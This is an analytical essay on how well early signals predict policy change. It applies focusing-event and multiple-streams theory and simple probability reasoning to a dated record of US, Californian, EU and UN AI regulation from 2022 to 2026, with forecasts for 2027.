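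### Disasters that changed policy and disasters that didn't

Thomas Birkland has studied sudden disasters as triggers for policy change. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. In *After Disaster* he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

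Birkland's 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, revisits the theory through cases often cited as proof that disasters change policy. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks didn't start work until more than a year later, so its findings can't have shaped the act. Aviation security followed a similar course. Security experts were already familiar with the idea of hijackers rushing the cockpit, and the reforms mostly collected old proposals, some of which had little to do with how the hijackers had got on board.

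The shootings at Columbine High School in 1999 prompted a wide range of explanations, from guns and video games to lax parenting. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were easy to legislate. Most of the other explanations led to no federal law.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island shows why timing alone can't establish what caused a policy change. Baumgartner and Jones found that the US nuclear industry's protected position had collapsed by 1974 and that new plants were already effectively no longer an option, though many people believe the accident ended the industry's growth. The accident did no visible damage, and the industry presented it to Congress as proof that its safety systems worked.

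Many disasters have little effect on policy. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Andrew in 1992 was the only hurricane to influence state policy as much as the earthquakes and other disasters the slides cover. Mowl, summarising Birkland's book, explains that earthquake specialists form a cohesive coalition that pushes for preventive measures, whereas debate about hurricanes centres on relief. Such a coalition is a useful early signal because anyone can observe it before an earthquake, though it doesn't help predict when the earthquake will happen.

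### Windows are easiest to see afterwards

Birkland concedes that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. He usually allows two years for this. Kingdon's framework has the same weakness, because a researcher who knows that a law passed will nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment shortly before it.

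In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg defend the multiple streams framework but report the criticism that much of the work using it tells stories instead of testing hypotheses. Reviews found 645 English-language articles that applied the framework between 2000 and 2022, and the vast majority of such studies are case studies. The framework's central hypothesis is now explicit, which is an improvement. It holds that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur pushes for change. But it doesn't specify how much more likely, and a few quantitative tests of separate parts of the framework don't establish this either.

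Case studies of successful reforms can show how often the three streams met before a reform, but not how often they met without one. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the signal is, compares the two rates. Suppose the streams had met before 90 of 100 reforms. If they had also met in 60 of 100 comparable periods without reform, the ratio would be 1.5 and the signal would be nearly useless. If they had met in only 9 of those periods, the ratio would be 10 and the signal would be much stronger.

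### A dated record of AI rules

An analyst can roughly check how much early signals mattered in AI policy since 2023 by listing what the public knew a year before each decision and then looking at what happened in between.

In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. Nothing suggested then that the government would soon impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and on 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required those developers to report their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. An observer in 2022 could have known that the president had this power, but not that the release of a chatbot would give him a reason to use it.

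By January 2024 Donald Trump had publicly promised to cancel the order, and the coming election looked close, so a fair forecast would have given the order about an even chance of lasting another year. Trump won in November and revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Part of the structure survived. The Commerce Department kept the AI safety institute it had set up under Biden but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal bill drafted in June 2026, gives the center its own section.

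In California, state senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and the full text, SB 1047, the following February. It would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, and it cleared every other stage before reaching Governor Gavin Newsom, who could stop it alone. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024 after heavy lobbying on both sides, though no disaster or scandal had intervened.

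When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he also appointed experts to advise on a replacement, and Wiener was likely to try again. An observer who looked only at the veto might have concluded that California had rejected regulation. The experts reported in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it drops SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement.

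Congress nearly blocked state AI laws in between. In July 2024 states were already regulating AI, and a national freeze on their laws was not a serious prospect. After Republicans won both chambers, the House put a ten-year freeze into its budget bill, which passed by a single vote in May 2025. A Senate compromise then collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The idea of overriding state AI laws survived that lopsided vote. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing his administration to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but spare child-safety protections, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). A June 2026 draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state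 laws* (2026). The Senate had rejected only one text in one bill, and many senators probably joined the majority only once the freeze was sure to lose.

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives asked for a two-year delay, and a European Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause". But it was also public that the bodies writing the technical standards companies needed were well behind schedule. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on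 AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US shift toward controlling AI models in 2026 was harder to foresee. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export controls, and in mid-2025 it was still removing AI rules. Over the next year, AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is probably the main reason the administration changed course. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events and concludes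 that the result is licensing in practice.

Press coverage from the weeks before the White House Accord provides a set of short-range forecasts. On 14 September, Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress. A day later, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on theirs, while Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said consensus was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) said neither Congress nor Trump was likely to act.

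The next day Trump and six AI companies announced an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The forecast was right about Congress and half wrong about Trump. The companies' promises are voluntary, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump's opposition to regulation, a public signal for two years, predicted the accord's voluntary form but not that there would be an accord.

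### Which signals held up

| Early signal | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted proposal | California's first bill came back as SB 53; the freeze on state laws came back as a three-year draft | SB 1047 itself; the dozens of federal bills so far |
| Date fixed in law | The EU's first bans (February 2025) and its duties for general-purpose models (August 2025); SB 53 (January 2026) | The EU's high-risk duties; Colorado's AI act, which the state delayed from February to June 2026 |
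| Existing legal power | The Defense Production Act in 2023; export controls in 2026 | Gave no hint of timing |
| Executive order | Part of the 2023 structure, under a new name | The 2023 order; the 2026 disclaimer of licensing |
| Lopsided vote | None | SB 1047's passage; the Senate's 99 to 1 |
| Official assurance | Trump's opposition to binding rules, so far | The European Commission's "no pause" |

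The top half of the table did better than the bottom half, though by less than it first appears. Three of the five statutory dates held, counting the EU's two high-risk dates as one decision. Five cases are too few to show whether such dates are a poor signal or a good one. If they really hold 40% of the time, three or more out of five would hold in about 32% of samples. If they hold 80% of the time, three or fewer would hold in about 26%.

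The dates that moved covered duties on a large number of businesses, many of which weren't ready. The dates that held mostly concerned outright bans or duties on a few large developers. Both changes were delays, and no date was brought forward. A forecaster should probably treat a statutory date as the earliest likely start, and check whether the standards and regulators are ready before relying on it. In the EU's case, that check would have pointed to a delay a year ahead, when the Commission's spokesman was still saying there would be none.

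Drafted proposals and existing powers predicted the content of policy better than its timing. Someone who had read the export-control rules in 2025 knew that the government could stop a company from offering a model abroad, and someone who had read SB 1047 could guess much of the debate over SB 53. But governments hold many powers that they never apply to AI, and most bills fail. Nobody has counted the unused powers and failed bills, so the table can't include a likelihood ratio for either signal.

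Some of the failures happened because the policies were easy to adopt and reverse. A president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Statutes take longer to pass and to repeal. Even the EU's delay took eight months from proposal to law, and it postponed the duties without repealing them.

### Four signals to test in 2027

#### Opinion polls

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. Yet Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on safety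 tests.

Hickok had already told Congress in March 2023 that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and no broad federal law followed. Public worry that is present in years both with and without legislation has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it does little to predict legislation. It would deserve more weight if Republicans who opposed regulation began changing their votes and cited their constituents as the reason, and less if concern stayed high through 2027 while party leaders gave AI bills no floor time.

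#### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. In a letter to both men, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks for a "day-one plan" and suggests a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to set guardrails quickly.

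Even if Democrats won 56 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper expected, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Schumer also had this chance in 2023, when he was majority leader. He ran much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, which Hickok and Rotenberg call a consequential mistake, and it produced a list of recommendations but no major law.

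Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a rough base rate. No broad federal AI safety law passed in the four years from 2023 to 2026, so the rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that one passes in 2027 and a 2 in 7 chance, or 29%, over the two years of the new Congress. If a newly elected majority with leaders competing over AI plans is twice as likely before such a law as otherwise, the odds double and the probability rises to 44%. The factor of two is a guess, and the threat of a veto is a reason to use a smaller one.

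If a single bill with Republican sponsors has cleared committee and is on the Senate's calendar by the summer of 2027, that would be strong evidence that a federal AI law will pass. So would a deal that imposes safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws, since both parties have already signed on to a draft that overrides them. A new committee with no power to write legislation, or several rival Democratic bills, would be evidence against a law passing.

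#### The Accord's deadlines

The September accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

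Hiring an auditor is cheap, so meeting the first deadline should count as only weak evidence that a company intends to accept real oversight. Missing it is stronger evidence that the company doesn't. Suppose 95% of companies with that intent would meet the deadline, as would 80% of those without it. If the probability of real intent starts at 50%, meeting the deadline raises it to 54%, and missing it lowers it to 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators in, so observers learn less when either appoints an auditor than when Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX does.

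An auditor's contract that grants access to unreleased models and the right to publish, and sets a completion date, would be better evidence. A team that existed under another name before the accord, or a roadmap without measurable controls, would be evidence to the contrary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. A proposed rule would be a much stronger signal than six appointments, because later administrations and courts would have to deal with it.

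#### The UN's year

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the deadline.

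Past efforts to set up international bodies have been discouragingly slow. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, but they didn't settle the terms until August 2025. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can carry out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which can, began operating in 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

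In Kingdon's terms, the problem has the world's attention, but the proposal isn't ready and the politics are doubtful. A General Assembly resolution by mid-2027 that opens negotiations on a specific text, with American and Chinese support, would make the deadline credible. If the new secretary-general doesn't repeat the call, or if governments produce only a statement of principles, the call will have been a signal with little commitment behind it.

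### What the record leaves out

The AI record contains about eight decisions over three years, but they provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence because several affected one another and the same few companies lobbied on nearly all of them. For example, the veto of SB 1047 led to SB 53, and the defeat of the freeze removed a threat to SB 53.

Hindsight affects which facts we notice as well as which cases we choose. In July 2025 the public record on the AI Act included thousands of documents, and the late technical standards stand out now because the delay happened. If the Commission had kept its dates, the spokesman's firm denial would seem like the obvious signal, and the late standards would seem like routine trouble. A fair test requires analysts to choose their signals and state their probabilities before the outcome is known, as forecasting tournaments require.

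Looking only at enacted rules also leaves out proposals that failed. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, and Congress didn't take up the plan for licensing advanced AI that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published in 2023. Both proposals addressed a problem and had prominent sponsors. Estimating how often such proposals become law would require finding all the failures too, and they leave much less of a record than the laws that passed.
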